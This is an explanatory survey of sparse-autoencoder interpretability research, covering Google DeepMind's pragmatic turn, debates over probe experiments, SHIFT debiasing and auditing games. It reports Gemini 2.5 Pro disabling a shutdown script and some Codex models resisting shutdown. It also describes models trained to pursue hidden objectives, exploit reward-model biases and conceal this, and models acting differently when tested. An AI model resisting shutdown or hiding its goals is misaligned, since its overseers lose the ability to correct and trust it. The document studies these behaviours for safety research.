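The team planned to explore three other areas. The first was model diffing, which means working out what changed between two versions of a model. The second was "model organisms" of deception, which are models trained to deceive so that researchers can study them. The third was reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

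In December 2025, the team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, a far larger set of SAEs than its 2024 collection. It covers every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes, and some of the SAEs have about a million latents. For the chat models, the team further trained the SAEs it had made for the base models, as it had recommended in March.

Releasing Gemma Scope 2 is consistent with the March decision, which was about research into SAEs rather than their use. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's team repeats that fundamental research on SAEs is no longer a priority and hopes the release will still be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour over many steps. Outside researchers would find it hard to train such a collection of SAEs, so a team can sensibly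 provide one even if it doesn't expect SAEs to transform the field.

The company's official announcement was less restrained than the team's forum posts. Google DeepMind (2025) compared the release to a microscope that lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about", and hoped the tools would speed up work on safeguards against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. In March, the team had said that current SAEs don't find the concepts needed to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones.

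### What did 2024 teach the team?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, gives the fullest explanation of the change. The team said it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. Dan Hendrycks, who had criticised interpretability for years, said that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for being open about the change.

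The post uses SAEs as its main example of how research can go wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation readable. The team measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It now considers relying on this measure a significant tactical error, and says it didn't learn much either way about its real question in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

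The team found that SAEs still work on large models, and it designed versions with smaller reconstruction errors. But it couldn't tell whether reducing the error by a tenth, for example, would let researchers do anything they couldn't do before. An SAE with no error would be very valuable but is probably unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. Subhash and Josh had reached a similar conclusion from their classification experiments, where better reconstruction didn't reliably improve results on the tasks people care about.

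The team learned much more from trying to use SAEs. Its prediction about classifiers was mostly false, and results on unlearning were also poor. But SAEs and related methods had helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows anything about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. It mentions one counterexample, the classifier for personal information that Goodfire built with Rakuten. The team doubts it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence by measuring reconstruction.

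This account is a little hard on the earlier work, some of which taught the team little but was necessary for more informative research later. Researchers could run large practical tests such as AxBench partly because Google DeepMind had already trained and published good SAEs for a whole family of models. Still, the team could have started using its SAEs sooner. Casper had been asking for tests on practical tasks since 2023, and the post thanks him as one of the people who made its points first.

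### How the new method works

The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well. Researchers usually can't test this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they pick a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress toward the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, a proxy task would be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team suggests asking whether success on the task would convince you that you had made progress, and choosing a different task if it wouldn't.

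The next step is to try the simplest methods first, as the team did when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, because Palisade, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction.

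Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found without depending on interpretability's own concepts. For example, they could show that steering with a direction for the concept of being tested changes how often the model blackmails someone. Showing that a latent affects the model and has a label about being tested isn't enough.

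By this standard, SAE research can still be worthwhile. The team remains excited about using SAEs to find evidence that a model is scheming, though it warns that many people already work on this. It would still require a suitable proxy task, and it doesn't accept a smaller reconstruction error as one.

A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a test and miss every careful liar. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but argues that this risk is present throughout it without being obvious. The post proposing the approach does name the danger, and it tells researchers to keep looking for ways their task could differ from their goal.

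One commenter argued that future models may differ from today's in ways that make today's successes irrelevant. For example, researchers can sometimes get a current model to reveal a secret by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter therefore preferred to test methods on models specially trained to be suspicious. The person who replied was happy to use such models to test one narrow prediction, but not to explore them freely, because that might only reveal quirks of the artificial training. The two mostly agreed by the end.

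### Does this drive out deep science?

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Charbel-Raphaël in 2023, was sceptical of how the team chose its projects. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years and asked researchers to explain how their work would help and where they had an advantage. Ngo expected this reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

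Ngo also worried that practical work could drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, which he thought much of AI safety was already doing. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could help developers fix those models, but it could also end up producing that kind of evidence. He said mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, and he was unsure whether much of the rest did more good than harm.

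Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied that most progress comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. He said several practical lines of research, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that they would work. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought incremental work could reduce the risk a lot.

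Ngo then clarified that he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which surprised Shah. Shah thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. An improvement that raises a 50% chance of success to 55% would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.2%. So if the outcome is uncertain, ordinary improvements should matter a lot. Someone could expect them to be useless if failure were almost certain, but Ngo doesn't think it is.

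Shah's argument works only if people can tell which changes are improvements, and Ngo doubts they can. He thinks engineering work can easily do harm, and that research is reliably good only if it aims at something principled. Shah thinks any group of researchers, including one devoted to basic science, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that practical safety work is clearly good on average. Neither offered evidence that could settle the disagreement.

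Another commenter objected to Ngo's view from the opposite direction, arguing that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI until recently, and so had helped create the danger that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that the field set this aside when deep learning let it pursue better scores instead.

The team had already addressed part of Ngo's objection in its post. It accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and says its own members disagree about how much of it there should be. Its recommendation is about what the next researcher should do. The team expects too many people to choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and argues that recognising great ideas is harder than persisting with them. But it also says it is pretty hard to tell whether ambitious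 reverse-engineering is overcrowded. This weakens the recommendation, which depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work.

The team's best example, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during Anthropic's audit, also supports Ngo's argument. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started that project by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Another project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before producing anything interesting. Google DeepMind's team attributes these successes to the group's good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't expect most readers to have either.

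David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defended curiosity at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), the written version of his talk, compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice. By 1600 they were making spectacles, which were practical and very valuable. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he showed that it could make out distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because researchers can take apart a second kind of intelligence.

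A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the story so that Galileo had an important question and an observation that could help answer it. This is fairly close to the grounded curiosity the team recommends. Ngo had said in 2023 that researchers should look for deep problems where they can get rapid feedback from reality. SAE researchers in 2024 had a deep problem, but they got little feedback on it from their usual measure of success. That history supports checking ideas against reality more than it supports giving up ambitious ones.

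Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the goal of completely understanding neural networks without defending SAEs. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the team's post, he cites as evidence of progress simpler and more faithful accounts of circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a task together. In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum user asked what the practical approach could offer that compares with complete understanding. The user suggested that it might let developers guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, while the practical approach seemed only to help with existing plans. This is a fair description of what each could achieve, but such a guarantee would require far more accurate explanations than anyone has produced for a large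 language model.

### Is pragmatic interpretability a trap?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that the new approach combines the disadvantages of research that aims to understand a model and research that aims to improve a practical result. Yogesh treats these aims as having separate measures of success. Working with activations takes extra effort, and it will often perform worse than simple methods that don't need them. If researchers judge it by that comparison, they will drop it even when it taught them something about the model. Yogesh fears that people will eventually recognise only better scores as progress. The essay therefore advises researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

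The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 in which a language model learns to describe Claude's activations in words. You can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and the description might include things that aren't in the activation. Anthropic itself reported these serious limitations. But the essay doesn't show that pressure to improve a practical score caused them, so they are weak evidence for the trap.

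Google DeepMind also requires a project to beat simple methods only if it proposes a new method, since there would be little reason to use one that loses. A project that offers an insight about a model instead has to make a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right. The insight also has to matter for safety, and researchers are supposed to drop an idea if they can't find a way to test it. Some slow and valuable work could fail these conditions, so part of Yogesh's worry remains.

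The essay doesn't explain how researchers who commit to understanding models should measure their progress. The team had faced this problem with SAEs in 2024, when it used reconstruction and sparsity to measure whether it understood models better. Its scores improved, but the team still couldn't tell how much more it understood.

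## Did the negative results test the right claim?

Researchers argued in the comments on Google DeepMind's March 2025 post about whether its main experiment had really tested SAEs. The exchange began on X, and Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, copied it to the forum. Nanda said SAEs still looked promising for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but his team had tested the more ambitious hope that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He thought such a decomposition should have done better at detecting harmful requests.

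Marks disagreed. He expected that even if an SAE matched the model perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might transfer no better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He thought that claim could have been true, though he found the arguments for it rather weak, and he was grateful to the team for testing it. But he took the result as a limitation of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

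### How a perfect SAE could lose

Here is a made-up case. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each kind of harm, such as poisoning or fraud, but none for harm in general. The direction for kind $i$ is

$$d_i = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,u_i$$

where $c$ is a direction that all the kinds share, and the $u_i$ are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. All of these have length one. A perfect SAE has one latent for each kind of harm. The training data cover 20 kinds, and the test data contain a new one.

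A probe on the 20 latents that were active in training classifies the training data perfectly. All 20 are off for the new kind of harm, so the probe scores it the same as harmless text. A linear probe can instead point along the average of the 20 directions, which gives the familiar kinds a score of 0.392 and the new kind 0.36. If harmless text scores close to zero, the linear probe detects the new kind too.

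Google DeepMind's SAE probes had a milder version of this problem. This shows that Marks's claim is coherent, but not that Gemma works like the made-up model.

Nanda could reply that the shared direction $c$ is what people wanted, and the SAE has no latent for it. He argued that if usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should be useful on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He took the size of the gap as further evidence that the SAE had missed the right concepts. In the made-up case, the SAE is perfect and still fails, so Marks has the better argument about whether the experiment tested completeness and crispness, and Nanda about whether a developer who wants to catch harmful requests should use an SAE.

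Marks would accept a test that relies partly on human understanding, for example one in which somebody reads the latents' labels and bans the irrelevant ones. In Google DeepMind's experiment, an algorithm chose the latents and nobody had to understand them. Kantamneni and colleagues had come close to Marks's version by using a language model to remove the least relevant latents, but this helped only a little. Smith and colleagues point out that removing accidental cues from their data had in effect banned some misleading latents, although removing the cues also helped the linear probe.

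Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* objects instead that most evaluations used good labels and test data similar to the training data, which could hide the value of SAEs. This fairly describes many of the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues used, but they also tried wrong labels and altered test data. Google DeepMind's test set had new sources and new ways of disguising harmful requests.

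### Do SAE probes just see less?

One commenter thought the comparison was unfair because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so its latents contain less information than the activation. The commenter added that latents are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can, especially if it is limited to a few latents.

The lost information is a handicap, as the linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions showed. But the rest of the argument doesn't follow, because the encoder applies a nonlinear threshold such as a ReLU.

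Suppose an activation is a single number, which is −2 or 2 for texts with some property and 0 for texts without it. A linear probe computes $c + wx$, so its scores for −2 and 2 average to its score for 0, and they can't both be higher than that score. An SAE with two latents pointing in opposite directions represents −2, 2 and 0 with the latent strengths (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 0). The sum of the two strengths separates the texts perfectly, and the SAE reconstructs every activation without error. Real SAEs contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions, although this doesn't mean many useful properties are arranged this way.

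You can also write any linear probe in terms of latents:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The last term is the part of the score that comes from the reconstruction error. Without that error, a probe on all the latents could do everything a linear probe can and more, which is the opposite of what the commenter claimed. Probes on latents are therefore handicapped by the error and by the limit on the number of latents. The limit was deliberate, and the commenter recognised it as the point of the experiment.

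The commenter's other, more useful idea was that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful", that has a correlation of 0.98 with harmfulness as the dataset defines it. If both are balanced yes-or-no labels, they disagree on 1% of examples. A good SAE should find the model's concept, and a probe on the SAE's latents would then make mistakes where the two differ. The commenter suggested using latents to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. Google DeepMind's labels deliberately ignored whether the model refused. If latents predicted refusals well but harmful intent badly, that would suggest the SAE had found the model's concept, which was different from the one people wanted.

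### Two lessons from a strong baseline

Marks also asked what you should conclude when a simple method does as well as an SAE. The task may have been easier than you thought, which makes the SAE's success on it less impressive. Or interpretability may beat simple methods less often than you thought, which matters for the whole field. Defects such as poor reconstruction, by contrast, count against SAEs specifically, at least for people who hadn't expected them.

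| Task | Strong simple method | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Linear probe | Interpretability is needed less often |
| Steering toward a concept, in AxBench | Prompting | Interpretability is needed less often |
| Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams look for a model's hidden flaw | Searching the training data by meaning | Interpretability is needed less often |
| Finding accidental cues in a dataset | Reading the text on which a linear probe scores highest | Another interpretability method can replace SAEs |
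| Removing gender bias from a classifier | Deleting gendered words | The task was easier than it seemed |

Marks sorted most of these himself. The AxBench entry follows from his later post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, which argues that ordinary training methods will usually work better if you can easily see the problem in a model's behaviour. The post gives steering with examples of the desired behaviour as one such case. It also lists building accurate classifiers and making models resist jailbreaks, so by this rule Google DeepMind had picked an unpromising task.

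The same post defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't qualify, since nobody needs to know what its direction means. By that definition, the SAE probes in Google DeepMind's experiment don't qualify either, because an algorithm picked their latents. Their loss to the linear probe therefore provides little evidence about interpretability in Marks's sense. The evidence for his conclusion is that the linear probe made almost no mistakes, which left very little for any other method to improve.

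Marks's sorting doesn't do much to defend SAEs, because a task that doesn't need interpretability doesn't need SAEs either. His argument mainly affects what researchers disappointed by SAEs should do next, since switching to another interpretability method won't help if simple methods already solve most of the problems.

### Removing a bias without labels for it

The task that Marks thinks is fair comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, his own paper with Rager and colleagues (2025). They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The aim was to classify professions correctly on the test data without training on any male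 nurses or female professors.

The team's method, SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that matter most to the classifier. You could switch latents off one at a time and measure how much the classifier's loss $m$ changes, but this is slow when there are many. SHIFT estimates the change for latent $i$ from its strength and the slope of the loss:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

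For example, if a latent has a strength of 2 and the slope is −0.3, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope may change as the strength falls to zero, so a more accurate version averages the slope over ten points. A person then reads the passages that activate each important latent most strongly, along with the words the latent promotes, and decides whether the latent is relevant to the task. SHIFT switches off the irrelevant latents, and the researcher can then retrain the classifier's last step on the same biased data.

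For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the team found 67 important latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant. For Gemma 2 2B, it judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. A gender score near 50 means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of people.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
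|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

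The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, they were about as accurate as classifiers trained on balanced data. The main competing method, the concept bottleneck, lets the classifier see only how closely a text matches a list of concepts, and it did quite well on Gemma. The team also wanted to try SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

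### Deleting the gendered words

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tested a much simpler method, which was to remove pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and then train an ordinary linear probe on Pythia. The probe's accuracy was 93.7%, and 89.2% for the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, it read layer 1. At layer 4, which SHIFT had used, its accuracy was only 86.5%, and someone with only the biased data might not know which layer to choose. The simple method still did far better than the original classifier at both layers.

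The post also looked at which latents SHIFT depends on. Ten of the 55 latents the team had switched off in Pythia came from an SAE on the embedding, which turns each token into numbers before the model combines it with other tokens. Latents from that SAE can detect only individual tokens.

| Latents switched off in Pythia, without retraining | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
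| Only the 10 from the embedding | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 | 84.0 | 58.5 |

The ten embedding latents were enough for 89% of SHIFT's gain in average accuracy and 93% of its gain in worst-group accuracy. The preprint, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), had already noted that many of the latents detect gendered pronouns or names. The other 45 latents also helped a lot by themselves, so SHIFT may do more than delete words. But this is weak evidence, because a latent in a later layer can also respond to a single word.

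Marks accepted the criticism. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he compares SHIFT to saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network used. The maps looked just as convincing for networks with random weights as for trained ones, and probably did little more than detect edges. Marks worries that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until somebody finds a task where it works and deleting words doesn't. He also resists arguing that word deletion would obviously fail on harder tasks, because SHIFT might fail on them too.

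Part of the original result still holds. Switching off the latents removed gender information thoroughly enough that the classifier didn't relearn it from the biased data. SHIFT can also expose a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting the words for a cue requires already knowing about it. But Marks isn't sure that interpretability is especially good at finding such cues. He still thinks interpretability could remove a known cue when almost no other method can, but the experiment supports this much less than it first seemed to.

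Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster method that matches SHIFT on this task with fewer latents. Its baselines include the concept bottleneck and a linear probe on SAE latents, but not word deletion. The forum post on SHIFT had proposed tests with concepts that matter more for safety. Examples included improving a deception detector and teaching a reward model (which scores answers during training) to tell correct answers from flattering ones.

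### Would anyone really lack the labels?

Marks calls his gender experiment a "fair fight", meaning that every method gets the same data. He is sure that if competitors could do whatever they liked, simply collecting or generating biographies of male nurses would beat SHIFT.

A commenter asked whether the problem would come up in practice. Anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead put that effort into making better data, which the commenter expected to be enough.

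Marks's examples vary in strength. In one, all the chest X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Better data could be collected in principle, but that might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. In another, a model pretends to share its developers' aims until it is certain it can escape. Any test the developers invent may contain signs that it isn't real, so they might never see the model misbehave. Marks's last example is a model that reports what it thinks people believe instead of what it believes itself. You could find questions on which the two differ, but you wouldn't know which answer was the model's own belief.

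The commenter's objection works well against the gender task and fairly well against the hospital case, where money would solve the problem. It is weaker against the other two cases, because more effort may not produce the missing data. Marks agrees that people should usually try to get better data first.

But SHIFT may also work worst where better data are hardest to get. A person can easily see that a latent for "she" has nothing to do with being a nurse. It would be much harder to tell a latent for "true" from one for "what clever people think is true", since both might be active on the same passages. When Marks first proposed SHIFT, he expected it to fail at this. He was more hopeful about a case where a model guarding a diamond might be tampering with the camera, since latents for cameras should be easier to recognise.

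Another commenter questioned whether SHIFT had done without the missing data, because the team labelled the latents by reading the passages that most activated them in a large collection of ordinary text. That text probably contains male nurses and female professors, which could help people tell a latent for gender from one for profession. Marks strongly expected that the biased biographies alone would have been enough to label the latents. Somebody could easily test this by relabelling the latents using only those biographies.

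### What are people now claiming?

By the end of the exchange, the participants were defending a more modest description of SAEs. The commenter who compared them to clustering algorithms thought such methods were good for a first look, but left things out and drew some boundaries in odd places, so people had to correct the groups by hand. Once you have a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably do better. Anyone training a detector for harmful intent already knows what they are looking for, so the classification results are about what you would expect from a tool suited to a first look.

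The commenter liked some of Anthropic's newer work for similar reasons. In that work, researchers accept manual corrections because they no longer assume that the method finds the model's true units. The commenter also thought that methods using only a model's text often explained today's models well enough, but that this might not continue.

Marks agreed with most of this and said he had always treated SAEs as fancy clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He realised that many people had instead seen them as a step toward enumerative safety, and he thought those people should change their minds a lot. He disagreed with Nanda about where the remaining value lies. Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thought most of it comes from overseeing what a model is thinking when no data isolate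 the thoughts you are worried about.

Marks doesn't think explanations need to be exact to be useful. He wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". He had described a core thesis of his research in nearly the same words in April 2024, before the negative results. Greenblatt, by contrast, demands near-perfect explanations, and if he is right, a vague one could be useless for the abilities that matter most. Both could be right about different tasks, since you don't need a complete account of a model to detect that it is representing a camera.

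If Marks is right, the inaccuracy of current SAEs doesn't explain why they have had so few practical successes, because even a rough SAE should do something useful that simple methods can't. But his own best example was a task that people could also solve by deleting a few words.

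## What are sparse autoencoders still good for?

By spring 2025, discovery was the use of SAEs that even disappointed researchers still defended. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general rule in *Position*. SAEs had done well when the researcher started with a question and needed to find the concept that answered it, but had lost to other methods when the researcher already had a concept and wanted to do something with it, such as steer toward a chosen topic. The concept doesn't have to be new. A researcher can know what surprise is without knowing whether it makes people click on headlines.

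Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed SAE could still be good at this. As a made-up example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 headlines are about protests, and these get 20 more clicks on average than the rest. A latent for protests is active on a random 60 of them and misses the other 40. The headlines that activate it still get about 19 more clicks on average than the others, so anyone searching for latents that predict clicks will find it. They can then ask a language model to mark every headline about protests and check the effect without using the SAE.

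SAEs aren't the only source of ideas, though, so they still have to beat other ways of finding the same things.

### Finding a hidden objective

The best-known test is an auditing game that Marks and others at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to find it.

The model first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers and hide that it was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

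Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found its objective using methods that included SAEs. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to find the objective. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Marks later accepted that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

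Later experiments used AI agents as the auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the SAE was mainly a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. This is plausible, because an auditor who labels a latent by reading the passages that activate it most may find the fake Oxford study among them, as a text search would.

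The team then ran its own version of the game with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team trained a new SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on ordinary text without the invented documents. An agent won if it discovered that the model had learned its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Did the NLA help? | Did the SAE help? |
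|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Not reliably |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No, search was enough | Not reliably |
| Both stages | Yes | Not reliably |

The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but it didn't reveal the idea that connected them. Agents with only the first stage's data did better than agents with all of it. Agents expected the cause of bad behaviour to be in the later training, so those with all the data mostly searched the later data and missed the documents.

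The comparison somewhat favours the NLA, which Anthropic invented. The team built the NLA from a copy of the secretive model, so it started with some knowledge of the documents. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, although the SAE could have benefited from that too. Even so, the SAE has little use in this game. It gave no reliable help to an auditor without the right training data, and an auditor who has that data can search it instead.

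*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's answers, especially ones that use another language model to write many varied prompts. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Marks's game relied partly on invented documents, so it may have been easier than a real investigation.

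This casts doubt on Peng and colleagues' view that auditing is a promising use of SAEs. They argue that SAEs are useful for finding unknown concepts, and an auditor doesn't know the hidden objective in advance, so SAEs should do well. But an SAE can reveal only concepts it has latents for, and it may have none for a concept that was rare in its training data.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

Google DeepMind's question-mark latent had exposed a flaw in the team's data that nobody was looking for.

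Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent told them apart with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. If the latent were only on or off, that score would mean that the shares of human and ChatGPT texts activating it differed by 64 percentage points. The team found that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and people's in a space.

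A linear probe exposed the same flaw by responding most strongly to punctuation when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Logistic regression also found wrongly labelled sentences in the grammar dataset, although it was much less accurate on them than the latent that had first made the team suspicious. The team's estimate that 25% of the labels were wrong may be too high, since English speakers who had checked the dataset earlier disagreed with only 13% of its labels.

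SAEs have some practical advantages over probes. Many latents already have labels on public websites, whereas interpreting a probe means running it over millions of tokens. An SAE can also separate several cues, while a probe combines them into one score, and the text that activates it most may reveal only the strongest cue. For example, in a dataset about which headlines appeared during Barack Obama's presidency, one latent with a label about strings of numbers had an AUROC of 0.78.

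Researchers still have to check the labels. The latent that best identified places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.99, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone who trusted that label would have reported a flaw the dataset didn't have.

Peng and colleagues describe a use that matters more for AI developers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Movva and others used an SAE to find what predicted these judgements. In the data they studied, people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might have thought of testing for toxicity but probably not for sustainability. Peng and colleagues don't mention another method for this example, so it shows that SAEs can find such problems, but not that other methods can't.

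### Suggesting hypotheses

The best comparison in favour of SAEs comes from research on collections of text. To learn what makes people click on a headline, Movva and others turned each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole text, and trained an SAE on the embeddings. They selected the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". They used the same method on speeches in the US Congress to find what distinguishes the parties. One latent from the speeches represented criticism of Congress for doing nothing, and another represented people named Katie or Kathryn.

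The researchers compared this method with serious alternatives: asking a language model for hypotheses directly, counting short phrases, and using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. They also tested their method without the SAE. The method with the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison seems fair, even though Movva is a lead author of both this work and the paper that cites it as evidence.

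It supports a different use from the one AI safety researchers had in mind. A social scientist who wants to explain clicks on headlines can check each hypothesis against the headlines themselves, so the latents don't need to match anything inside the embedding model. The objections about true features and faithful reconstruction matter much less here.

Researchers have also used SAEs to compare what two models write. One study found that the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for this in advance.

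The main example of forming hypotheses about a model's internals is a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, which used close relatives of SAEs. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before Claude started the second line. This suggested that Claude had planned its rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by changing the activations. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of units tracked the last digit, 5, while another tracked the sum as roughly 40 plus 50, and together they gave 95.

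These are good discoveries, but researchers can now make some of them with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find the same sort of planning in Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the NLA's description of the plan to replace a rabbit with a mouse, turned the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction, and used it to change Claude's rhyme about half the time.

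Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still not want more SAE research, because the most important problems might involve known concepts. Many of the important problems in AI safety do. For example, developers who want to catch deception or sabotage already know roughly what they are looking for, even if they don't know what form it will take.

### SAEs in Anthropic's audits

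Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate its own models. In June 2026, it described the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model does something worrying, then look for important latents active in it, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can use such a latent as a probe to monitor other transcripts. They can also build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular answer. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers also steered the model with latents, though contrasting prompts worked as well.

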